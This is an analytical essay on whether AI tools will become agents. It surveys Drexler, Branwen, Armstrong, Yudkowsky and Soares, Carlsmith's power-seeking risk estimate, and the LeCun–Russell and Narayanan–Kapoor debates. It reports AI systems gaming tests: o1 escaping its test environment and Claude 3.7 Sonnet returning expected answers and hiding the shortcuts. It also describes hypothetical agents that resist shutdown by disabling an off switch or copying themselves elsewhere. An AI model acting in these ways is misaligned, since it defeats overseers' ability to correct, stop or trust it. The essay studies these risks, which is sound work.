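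A deadline alone does not remove the incentive to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the job is worth 100 points and the system has a 98% chance of finishing. Breaking into a neighboring company's computers would raise the chance to 99%. If the objective counts only the job, the break-in adds one point to the expected score, so the system has a reason to do it even though its objective covers nothing beyond the six weeks. If the objective also subtracts 5 points for using anyone else's computers, the break-in lowers the expected score by 4 points.

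In 2023 Drexler stated the condition more fully. The objective should be limited in time, space and scope, and it should penalize resource use and side effects. This supports his claim that bounded goals *need not* lead to power-seeking. But designers would have to decide in advance which side effects to penalize, and they could easily miss one.

An organization that uses AI services may have open-ended goals of its own. Drexler thinks it would be natural for companies, or AI agents, to seek power with the help of services that don't seek it themselves. For example, a company could use a hundred well-behaved services to ruin its competitors, with each service doing only its assigned task. He also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he asks for more research on how to prevent this.

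### Why he expected dangerous agents anyway

Drexler wrote in 2019 that dangerous agents could be built, though people sometimes read him as expecting none. He thought artificial general intelligence was likely to be developed "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to build it, and he expected advanced services to make building it easier. A service that can develop almost any software can develop a dangerous agent. In his 2023 comments, he said that the development of general agents "seems likely", and that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

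Drexler's reasons for expecting agents to be built mostly differ from Bengio's, which were chiefly profit, national security and the advantage of systems that can work unattended. In 2023 Drexler said he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents were more valuable than services. He thought researchers favored such agents out of intellectual and institutional habit, because it is easy to imagine an AI as a person, and for bragging rights.

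Language models also made him think that general agents would be easier to build. A model that has learned to imitate people can play someone who wants to conquer the world if a user prompts it to, which Drexler called "far from reassuring". *Agenty AGI* reports a related idea, that intelligence and agency are independent and intelligence is the hard part. This supports Drexler's argument that people can get the benefits of intelligence without an agent, but it also implies that once intelligence exists, somebody can easily add agency.

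Drexler wrote in 2023 that he expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious people. He had earlier singled out one particularly difficult problem, programs that try to make as much money as possible. One reader of the 2023 comments used that case against him. Services might supply everything the productive economy needs, but a person who only wants more money would have an obvious use for an agent that earns it without supervision. This is a good counterexample if by "value" Drexler means value to the buyer, but his claim is easier to defend if he means value to everybody.

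Developers who refrain from building agents give up something valuable if Bengio is right, but very little if Drexler is right. On Drexler's view, an agreement not to build agents should therefore be more attractive, but any small group that ignores it can probably build an agent with widely available technology.

Drexler was less alarmed than Bengio partly because, in 2019, he expected very capable services to come before dangerous agents. A dangerous agent would then arrive in a world that already had equally capable systems for detecting and containing it. That would leave P(A), the probability that somebody builds powerful agents, high but reduce P(C|A), the probability that those agents cause a catastrophe. His 2023 concession weakens this argument, because if general agents are easier to build than he had thought, they may arrive before the defenses do.

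### Does he still expect them?

His more recent essays are harder to read as forecasts. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that people expect AI to want to survive because every intelligence they have met came from evolution. Every animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so survival shaped everything else about it. AI training selects settings for how well they do on the tasks, not for the system's own survival. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle, where people select for traits they find useful or pleasing.

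Drexler thinks AI could still behave like an animal fighting for its life. Like Bengio, he thinks a language model can pick up such behavior from human writing. Reinforcement learning or a company's pursuit of profit could also produce it. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers can change. This is encouraging, but it doesn't protect against developers who don't want to change them.

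The essay's title has probably encouraged the misreading, and Drexler admits in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that it "drops important qualifiers". In January 2026 he revised the essay, renamed it *The Resource Frame*, and added a list of claims he is not making, including that AI cannot pursue goals and that capable AI is automatically safe. Both versions say that AI could behave in dangerously agent-like ways if somebody designed it to, and that such behavior might also emerge without design. In the *Framework* essay he says that unified agents "may be developed", that he doesn't know which possibilities will become real, and that predictions are "for spectators".

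In these essays he neither repeats nor withdraws the 2023 forecast. The accurate way to cite Drexler on how likely dangerous agents are is to quote "seems likely" and give the date.

He has become clearer about a different danger, and his primary concern in *The Resource Frame* is that developers will select for systems that please people, with terrible results for human judgment and values. His example is social media, where software did what its makers selected it to do and still caused addiction and polarization. This danger could be catastrophic even if no AI escapes human control, so it is mostly separate from the dispute about agents.

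Drexler also claims that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs do not. This is fair against someone who says that capability is dangerous in itself. But someone who forecasts that nobody will build a dangerous agent has the heavier burden, since the forecast has to hold for every developer.

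In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler lists Bengio with Alan Turing and others who treat AI safety as a contest between people and machines, and quotes him asking what would happen if a superintelligent AI had dangerous goals. Bengio's question is relevant as long as someone might build such an AI, which Drexler accepts, even if not every superintelligent AI would have goals.

### Would a single agent be faster?

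The most serious challenge to "no compelling value" concerns speed. In military planning, the side that completes the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) sooner can move again before its enemy has responded. Some readers of Drexler's 2023 comments argued that a single agent with all the information would beat a system of services that has to pass plans between proposers, critics and a human committee. One of them wanted people to build well-behaved "guardian" agents fast enough to match hostile ones. Another said that an army that automates slightly less than its rival may lose, so each side needs to be able to automate everything.

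Drexler had answered part of this in 2019. He accepts that the need for quick reactions will push armies and businesses to give machines tactical control, even at some risk. He thinks strategic decisions are different because more is at stake, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. In *The Open Agency Model* he similarly distinguishes games and driving, which have "fast decision cycles", from building a factory or developing a drug.

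In slow projects, leaving decisions to people adds little delay, which supports Drexler. If a round of laboratory work takes 90 days and the scientists take one day to choose the next step, choosing takes up about 1% of the time. In a cyberattack, defensive software might need one minute for each move and a person might need ten minutes to approve it, so each move would take eleven times as long. But AI may also speed up the slow projects. If it cuts the laboratory work to 9 days, the same day of deliberation takes up 10% of the time, and a competitor gains much more by skipping it. Drexler himself expects AI to speed up almost every stage of building things, so waiting for people should take up a growing share of the time.

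The line between tactics and strategy is not very firm either. A trading program that makes thousands of small decisions can leave a bank with a position that no manager chose. Two air-defense systems could each respond sensibly to the other and still start a war before any minister knows about it.

The argument that a single agent could see everything is weaker, because Drexler divides roles and authority, and a planning system can still see all that the agent would. The delay comes from waiting for people with the authority to decide, and removing the delay means taking that authority away from them.

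Drexler's later answer to the problem of war is to reduce the reasons for racing. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he argues that no country can be confident of winning an AI race, since it cannot know what its rivals have built in secret or how a fight between AI systems would go. He also argues that a bigger share matters less when there is vastly more to share. He assumes that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm. If a country owns half of the world's resources and the total grows a thousandfold, it gains ln 1,000, about 6.9. Taking 90% instead of half would add only ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.6, so gambling for the larger share makes little sense if it seriously endangers the growth.

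This is a decent reason for governments to cooperate, if their leaders care about wealth in roughly this way. Many care more about security, and Drexler agrees that abundance does not provide it. He would add inspections that reveal threats without exposing other secrets, and large defensive forces that both sides can verify. Until those exist, a general who believes the enemy has taken humans out of its decisions has a strong reason to do the same. The argument is even weaker for a trading firm, which can make money today by being a second faster and doesn't expect to destroy the world by doing so.

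## Why others think tools give way to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen also begins *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with the trading firm that profits from being a second faster. He argues that agents will beat tools in the market and also become more intelligent. Other writers point out that a little software can turn a tool into an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training an AI to do hard things makes it pursue goals, whether or not anyone wants it to.

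### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose an AI adviser takes one second to find a good trade and a human trader takes another second to approve it. Even if the firm buys an adviser that answers instantly, each trade still takes a second, so the firm can at most double its speed. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else makes the process at most 1/h times as fast.

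A trading program that places its own orders avoids this limit, and the gain from removing the trader grows as the software gets faster. Removing the trader doubles the firm's speed if the software needs one second to give its advice, and makes the firm 101 times as fast if it needs a hundredth of a second. Branwen concludes that a firm may eventually prefer an autonomous system even if it is worse in many other respects. He is not surprised that software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran up heavy losses before staff could intervene, because he thinks no firm could stay profitable with many people slowing down its trades.

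People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s players left most of the game to the program and picked among the moves it suggested, and their choices still helped a great deal. From around 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings before the game.

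Every chess game has a result, so players could see that they were getting in the software's way. A bank that makes thirty-year loans takes much longer to find out whether its loan officers improve on the software, and it may want a person who can answer to a regulator. Branwen accepts that the law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but says "the pressure will always be there".

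I find this convincing for agents in the weak sense.

A trading program can act a thousand times a second and still do nothing except buy and sell shares up to a fixed limit. Competition gives a trading firm a reason to let the program act without a human trader's approval, but no reason to let it rent computers or hire people. Competition is therefore a weaker reason to expect strong agents than to expect programs that act without approval.

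Branwen's YouTube example concerns goals rather than speed. YouTube had used software that predicted which video a viewer would watch next. It switched to software trained by reinforcement learning, which also accounted for how a recommendation would affect later viewing. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Both versions ran without waiting for a person and could only recommend videos, so the company gained by choosing outputs for their effect on viewers. This is evidence that buyers will sometimes pay for goal-directedness itself.

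### Choosing what to learn

Branwen also claims that agents learn better, because they can seek out the data they need. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a compound becomes toxic to cells. A system that chooses its own tests can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time. Ten tests narrow the answer to about a milligram. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand tests.

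In general, reaching an error of ε on a problem like this takes about 1/ε random examples but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Real problems are rarely this simple, but for more ordinary experiments Branwen mentions gains of 50% or more from concentrating on whatever is hardest to estimate.

He applies the same idea to how long a system works on a question, what it looks up and how it designs its successor. His best-known case is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because this took it into positions that the human games didn't contain. Expert games also leave out terrible moves, so a program that has studied only those games may respond badly to a move no expert would make.

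Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible systems, but a company wants to know how good a system it can get for its money. The agent has to learn when to leave things alone, and Branwen says the proof assumes there is enough data for it to do so. He also concedes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and that training an agent can take much more computing power.

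Language models are a problem for this half of his case, since they learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* judged that both camps had been "fairly wrong". AI had become more general than the tool camp expected, yet it was still "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the writer, who had thought so much general ability would require agency but still expected agents to come. The description fits early chatbots better than the agents companies have built since. Those chatbots are good evidence that a tool can be very capable, though an agent might be more capable still.

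Branwen also counts too many things as actions. His list includes attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Modern language models rely on attention, so by this standard even a plain text predictor is slightly agentic. But a system can choose where to look, or which dose to test, without preferring any particular state of the world. Bengio's Scientist AI would choose experiments for what they reveal and leave people to carry them out. Branwen's evidence shows that choosing helps a system learn, but not that the system needs goals in the world.

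Branwen would probably answer that a business would find it hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, but drivers follow its routes and change the traffic. Branwen assumes that Google also tests different versions on its users and keeps what increases usage. He therefore calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent", even if nobody designed it as one. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection in their consequence-invariant training, so a company that adopted their method would have to give up a common and profitable practice.

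### Turning a predictor into an agent

A buyer who wants an agent doesn't have to wait for a company to sell one. Suppose the owner of a small online shop has a model that only predicts text. Her goal, G, is to sell more, and she writes a short program that works like this:

1. The program sends the model a description of the shop and asks what an expert marketer with goal G would do next.
2. The model predicts that the marketer would email the 40 customers who left goods in their baskets.
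3. The program sends the emails.
4. The program adds the result to the description: six people bought something and two complained.
5. The program sends the longer description to the model and asks again.

The next answer might be to offer a discount, and the hundredth might be to borrow money for advertising. The model never changes and has no memory. Each action is f(G, h), where f is the model, G is the goal, and h is the history of actions and results, which the program extends after every step. The text contains the goal and the memory, the program provides the affordances, and the model supplies the intelligence. Together they make an agent by Bengio's definition, although the model alone may not be one.

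As Bengio and colleagues warned, the owner could run the same loop by hand, so a developer who sells a capable tool can't be sure customers won't turn it into an agent. Whether a customer could make a strong agent this way depends largely on whether the model's answers stay good over hundreds of steps.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes two ways a predictive model can fail when it is run in a loop as an agent. One is the "auto-suggestive delusion", in which the model treats its own output as evidence of something it never observed. Suppose a model learned from the records of doctors who order a certain scan when they see a rash, but don't write the rash down. If the model happens to order the scan, it may continue as though the patient had a rash.

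The other failure, "predictor-policy incoherence", can make the system too cautious. Suppose a model is trained on games by chess players of mixed ability. An attack wins 80% of the time with excellent play afterwards but only 30% with ordinary play, while a quiet move wins 50%. The model predicts that ordinary play will follow, so it chooses the quiet move, even if it could have played the attack well.

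More data of the same kind does not remove these problems, but retraining the model on its own actions and their results can. Simply running a predictor in a loop may therefore produce a mediocre agent. The obvious way to improve it is to train the predictor as an agent, which removes much of what made the predictor safe.

An agent built around a predictor may at least be easy to switch off. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (corrigible systems let people correct them or shut them down) argues that an ideal predictor has no preference about the off switch. The program around it is simple software that an operator can stop, which is an advantage over an agent with goals hidden in its network. However, the program carries out whatever the model predicts an expert determined to achieve G would do, and that might include copying the program to a rented computer. Stopping the original would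 then achieve little.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools seem largely harmless, but that people will probably make agents anyway because researchers love making things. If the tools are already excellent planners by then, the first ambitious agents will be able to use them. The essay therefore considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down language-model planners, so that influential agents arrive before such good planners exist.

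Drexler hoped instead that capable services would come first, because they could help people detect and contain a dangerous agent. Good planning tools would help both the agent and the people trying to contain it, and it is hard to say which would gain more. But speeding up the development of agents makes sense only if they are nearly certain to be built anyway. If people could choose not to build them, the policy would create the danger it was meant to reduce.

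### Could the best plan be to use an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, imagines asking a tool AI for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the resources its user has. The best plans make good use of the best resources, which include the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. The plan could also be less explicit, such as copying the software into another system or arranging for people to keep consulting the AI and following its advice.

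Contrary to one objection, a system could devise such a plan without already being an agent. A route planner can rank a toll tunnel first without preferring that anyone drive through it. Similarly, a system without a goal could rank "run this software automatically" first simply because that plan would work best, though it would need an accurate model of its own abilities to do so.

The objection is much stronger against Armstrong's further claim that the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. A system with that motive would choose what to report for its effect on the reader, so it would already be goal-directed. Armstrong says that whether a tool would mislead people about its plan depends on how they programmed its preferences. Only the argument about ranking applies to a tool without preferences about the world.

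A reader of Armstrong's post suggested telling the AI to do some finite task "and stop". A tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no reason to create an agent that went on making them. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, but the plan can still create an agent. Limiting the goal reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Another reader imagined a machine with one module for each of two types of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first type as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay to cover part of the cost. The machine completes the task but loses a module its owner will need later.

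In the harmless version of Armstrong's story, a person still decides whether to follow the plan. A manager who reads that full automation would save $2 million a year may agree to it without being manipulated. This resembles Branwen's argument about competition, except that here the manager learns what an agent would be worth from the tool's honest answer.

### Training on hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can keep very capable systems as tools, even if they want to. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, meaning that a developer chooses a training process and gets whatever behavior that process rewards.

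Suppose an AI is being trained to repair a large program. Its first repair fails, a file is missing and one of the tests is broken. Training rewards successful attempts, so it strengthens whatever got the AI past these obstacles, such as trying again or looking for a different approach. An AI learns little of this persistence from one-step tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to grow as the tasks get harder, and write that AIs trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven".

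They give examples of AIs taking initiative that nobody asked for. OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model sometimes wrote code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. Some users said it also hid these shortcuts in other files.

This is good evidence that training can produce behavior developers don't want and can't easily remove. It is weaker evidence of lasting goals, because the goal of passing a test can end when the test does. These systems were also trained in ways that reward success at tasks, so their behavior doesn't show that a system trained only to predict accurately would pursue goals as strongly.

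If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the premise that AI without goals is safe might still be true, but it wouldn't apply to any highly capable system. A skeptic could no longer offer capable tools as the alternative to agents. People would have to choose between accepting goal-directed systems and stopping short of high capability.

Bengio agrees with part of this, since he counts models tuned by reinforcement learning as goal-directed. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks another kind of training could produce a very capable system without goals. Language models partly support his view, because they learned so much from prediction alone. But nobody has yet shown that a predictor trained his way can do the hardest work, where Yudkowsky and Soares expect drive to be most useful.

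Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bengio, point out that companies are building agents on purpose because it is profitable. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that decided against selling agents might still produce one by accident.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith put a number on the incentives to build agents when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS:

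- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo makes plans, but its model covers only a Go board, so it lacks the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's definition requires. A language model that writes a business plan doesn't qualify either, unless it chose the plan to promote an objective of its own. But a system that can only answer questions might qualify. Carlsmith's definition therefore depends much less on the actions a system can take than Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents did.

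Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect people to build APS systems. He puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product or winning a war involves predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, often with little room for trial and error. Training a general planner and then adapting it might also be the most efficient way to automate many separate tasks. Finally, a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, might learn to plan, and its designers might not be able to tell.

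He counts all of these as "incentives", a broader use of the word than usual. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. His probability therefore includes cases where people build agents without particularly wanting them.

Carlsmith also considers whether a group of simpler systems could do the work, as Drexler proposes. To automate a chief executive's long-term planning, one system might propose plans and another predict their effect on earnings. A third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divide it into tasks. None of these systems has to pursue the company's earnings by itself, but the combination does, so dividing the work doesn't necessarily make the whole less agentic. People could still perform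 some of the steps as a check, though Carlsmith expects pressure to automate those steps too.

He has doubts about his own argument. Translation and many other tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. He also thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little understanding of the broader situation around them. He gave an 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems if they became possible and affordable by 2070. Most of the other 20% was for the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful.

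This is the second of six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
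| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it unstable. He also said it was a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the steps was false. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate steps. His 80% for incentives therefore dates from 2021 and may have changed since.

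Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He then decided his estimate for the fourth step was too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

The first two steps multiply to 52%, which is roughly Carlsmith's P(A), although strong incentives to build something don't guarantee that anyone will build it. The other four multiply to about 10%, roughly his P(C|A). If the incentives were certain, his total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%. A skeptic who put the chance of strong incentives at 5% and accepted his other estimates would get about 0.3%.

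## Skeptics who accept the premise and dispute the forecast

Few prominent skeptics would defend a figure as low as 5%. Most of them expect companies to build agents of some kind, and what they doubt is that the agents will be dangerous. Their reasons amount to four forecasts:

1. Nobody will give AI dangerous drives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in 2019, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow have made similar arguments.
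2. Poorly controlled agents will make too many mistakes to be profitable, so buyers and regulators will keep people in charge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold this view.
3. Organizations will adopt AI slowly enough to correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this too.
4. Agents will get most of their intelligence from predictors that have no goals, and many rival agents will share those predictors. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued this in 2023.

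Nobody on this list predicts a world without agents. In the formula for total risk, they mostly accept the value of P(A) but assign a lower one to P(C|A), the probability of a catastrophe if somebody builds powerful agents.

### Goals without a survival instinct

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in early primates, whose intelligence helped them gain status and reproduce. They point out, as Drexler later would, that AI never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. They add that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker similarly blames the fear of a robot uprising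 on a muddled idea of intelligence that includes a will to power.

LeCun and Zador's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to want power for its own sake. But they also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", so they assume the machines will have goals. Stuart Russell objected that having a goal is enough to give a machine a reason to seek power.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook exchange in which Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, a person will switch the robot off on the way with probability p, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore better for any p above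 zero, even though nobody has programmed hatred or fear into the robot.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where engineers are smart enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it an objective like that. He said they could subtract c points for pressing the button, so that the robot would press it only if p were greater than c. He also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that engineers can add new terms to its objective when something goes wrong, and that a machine built only to stop rogue machines would beat a rogue one with similar computing power. Zador added that attacking people is risky. If pressing the button creates a probability r that somebody retaliates and stops the robot, the robot gains from pressing it only when r is less than p.

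Russell was right that dangerous behavior does not require a survival instinct. LeCun was right that designers can penalize a danger they know about, but they can miss others, which is also the difficulty with Drexler's bounded goals. A robot that loses points for pressing the button could lock the kitchen door instead. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch and leave people unharmed, and Russell pointed out that he wants to prevent that too.

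*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* finds confusion on both sides and treats the probability of power-seeking as the real issue. That seems fair, because Russell's robot shows that seeking control can be the best way to reach a harmless goal, and Zador's objections show that it often isn't. Neither shows how often it would be the best way to reach the goals that companies actually set.

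LeCun and Russell discussed Facebook as one of their real cases. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction of bad side effects, while Russell saw it as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The exchange supports both views, but Facebook's software could not resist the change, so the case provides little evidence about a system that could.

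Bengio, who moderated, replied most directly to the forecast by asking how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous AI. He thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem of machines with the wrong values, while Russell would not. If that 99.9% applied separately to each of 100 developers, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one failed.

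LeCun had not changed his mind by October 2023, when he called fears of extinction "preposterous", according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026). Bengio has moved away from his 2019 view that it was reasonable to hope for a solution and that machines able to defeat human safeguards were not coming soon.

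Fortnow's argument is more about the meaning of words. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes a computer as a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions and therefore has no wants. He writes that behavior that looks goal-directed is a property of the system's training, not evidence of independent agency. But by his own account, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that people can reason about AI as though it had desires. A chess program doesn't want to win, but an opponent will play better by expecting it to protect its king. Fortnow could therefore be right that computers have no wants without changing the estimate of P(A) or P(C|A).

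He also mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have a given property. He uses the theorem to explain why people mistake complexity for desire. It is also a problem for LeCun, because engineers can't rely on reading the code to check a safeguard, although they can check programs deliberately kept simple.

The forecast that nobody will give AI dangerous drives would gain support if developers gave very capable agents long, open-ended jobs and the agents still accepted shutdown in situations their training hadn't covered. An agent that disabled its own monitoring to finish an ordinary task would be evidence against the forecast, whether or not the agent felt anything.

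Evidence from artificial tests needs more careful interpretation. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize it needs to survive. The magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that in a test he had cited, the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. If a chatbot tries to survive under those instructions, that supports Russell's claim about what such a goal leads to, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who thinks sensible people won't set goals like that.

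### Agents that make too many mistakes to sell

Narayanan and Kapoor put less trust in designers' good sense and more in buyers' self-interest. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and calls it a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic new policies.

They agree with Branwen that a person who has to approve every action either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect companies to use controls that don't need constant approval. An airline's refund agent, for example, might be allowed to pay out up to $500 and have access only to bookings. Other software would stop it if refunds exceeded $20,000 in an hour, and staff could reverse any payment within a day. People would spend more and more of their working time specifying what such systems should do and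 monitoring them.

Companies would pay for these controls because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the refund agent saves $5 on each request compared with a clerk, and each mistake costs $200. The airline breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. At 5% it loses $5 a request, so it will either improve its controls or go back to clerks.

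Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of the difference in commercial success. They are probably right, but the comparison includes only a few companies, and Cruise lost its license because a regulator took it away. Car crashes are also easy to notice and to blame on somebody.

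The incentive is weaker when other people pay for the mistakes. If the airline's customers bear $150 of each $200 mistake, the airline breaks even at an error rate of 10%. At 5%, it earns $2.50 a request while costing its customers $7.50. Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in the history of industry, citing meatpacking, mining and steamboats among other examples, and say such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs. So their forecast depends on competent regulators as well as self-interested buyers.

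Buyers must also be able to tell which agents are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. They use the case to explain why organizations are slow to adopt complex models for important decisions. But hospitals did use the tool, so it is also an example of buyers accepting an unreliable product.

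Their more recent work makes this problem look worse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from accuracy, including whether an agent behaves consistently and whether its failures are predictable. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks and always fails at the same kind, a company can give that kind to a person, but if it fails at random, the company has to check everything. Gilbane Advisor (2026) quotes their complaint that the industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, "or even a good definition". Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (2026) describes an agent that struggled with a fairly simple sorting exercise in a spreadsheet and later built a sophisticated budget model. This supports the claim that agents are unreliable, but it does not show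 that buyers will turn them down, because a buyer who can't measure reliability may rely on an impressive demonstration.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment (giving an AI goals that match what people want). Businesses are good at noticing frequent mistakes, but an agent that did its job well for years and caused a disaster only in very rare circumstances would pass every commercial test until the disaster happened. Similarly, Bengio's drivers, who slow down only where they know there is a speed detector, would look reliable to anyone reading the detectors.

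Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified systems and needs separate study. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out one of Bengio's main reasons for expecting agents to be built, so a skeptic can't use their argument to reject a forecast that includes military AI.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies that limit and monitor their agents should do better than companies that don't, and should keep those controls even under competitive pressure. It would be evidence against their view if companies kept giving agents more authority and less supervision after expensive failures. Evidence that agents were becoming more reliable would be harder to interpret. Better controls might be the cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but rarer mistakes also give a company less reason to pay people to watch for them.

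Narayanan and Kapoor offer two more specific predictions, which test whether people will remain capable enough to supervise AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If an agent could easily out-argue its supervisors, it could talk them out of stopping it. The persuasion prediction is hard to test. When researchers had a model try to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often give to charity willingly. They admit they haven't worked out how much to allow for ordinary human weaknesses, such as running out of patience.

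### Decades to adjust

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. A company can release a new model in a day, but other people have to build products around it, and organizations have to change how they work. Their main example is electricity, which had done little for measured productivity nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

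They expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes matter most. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

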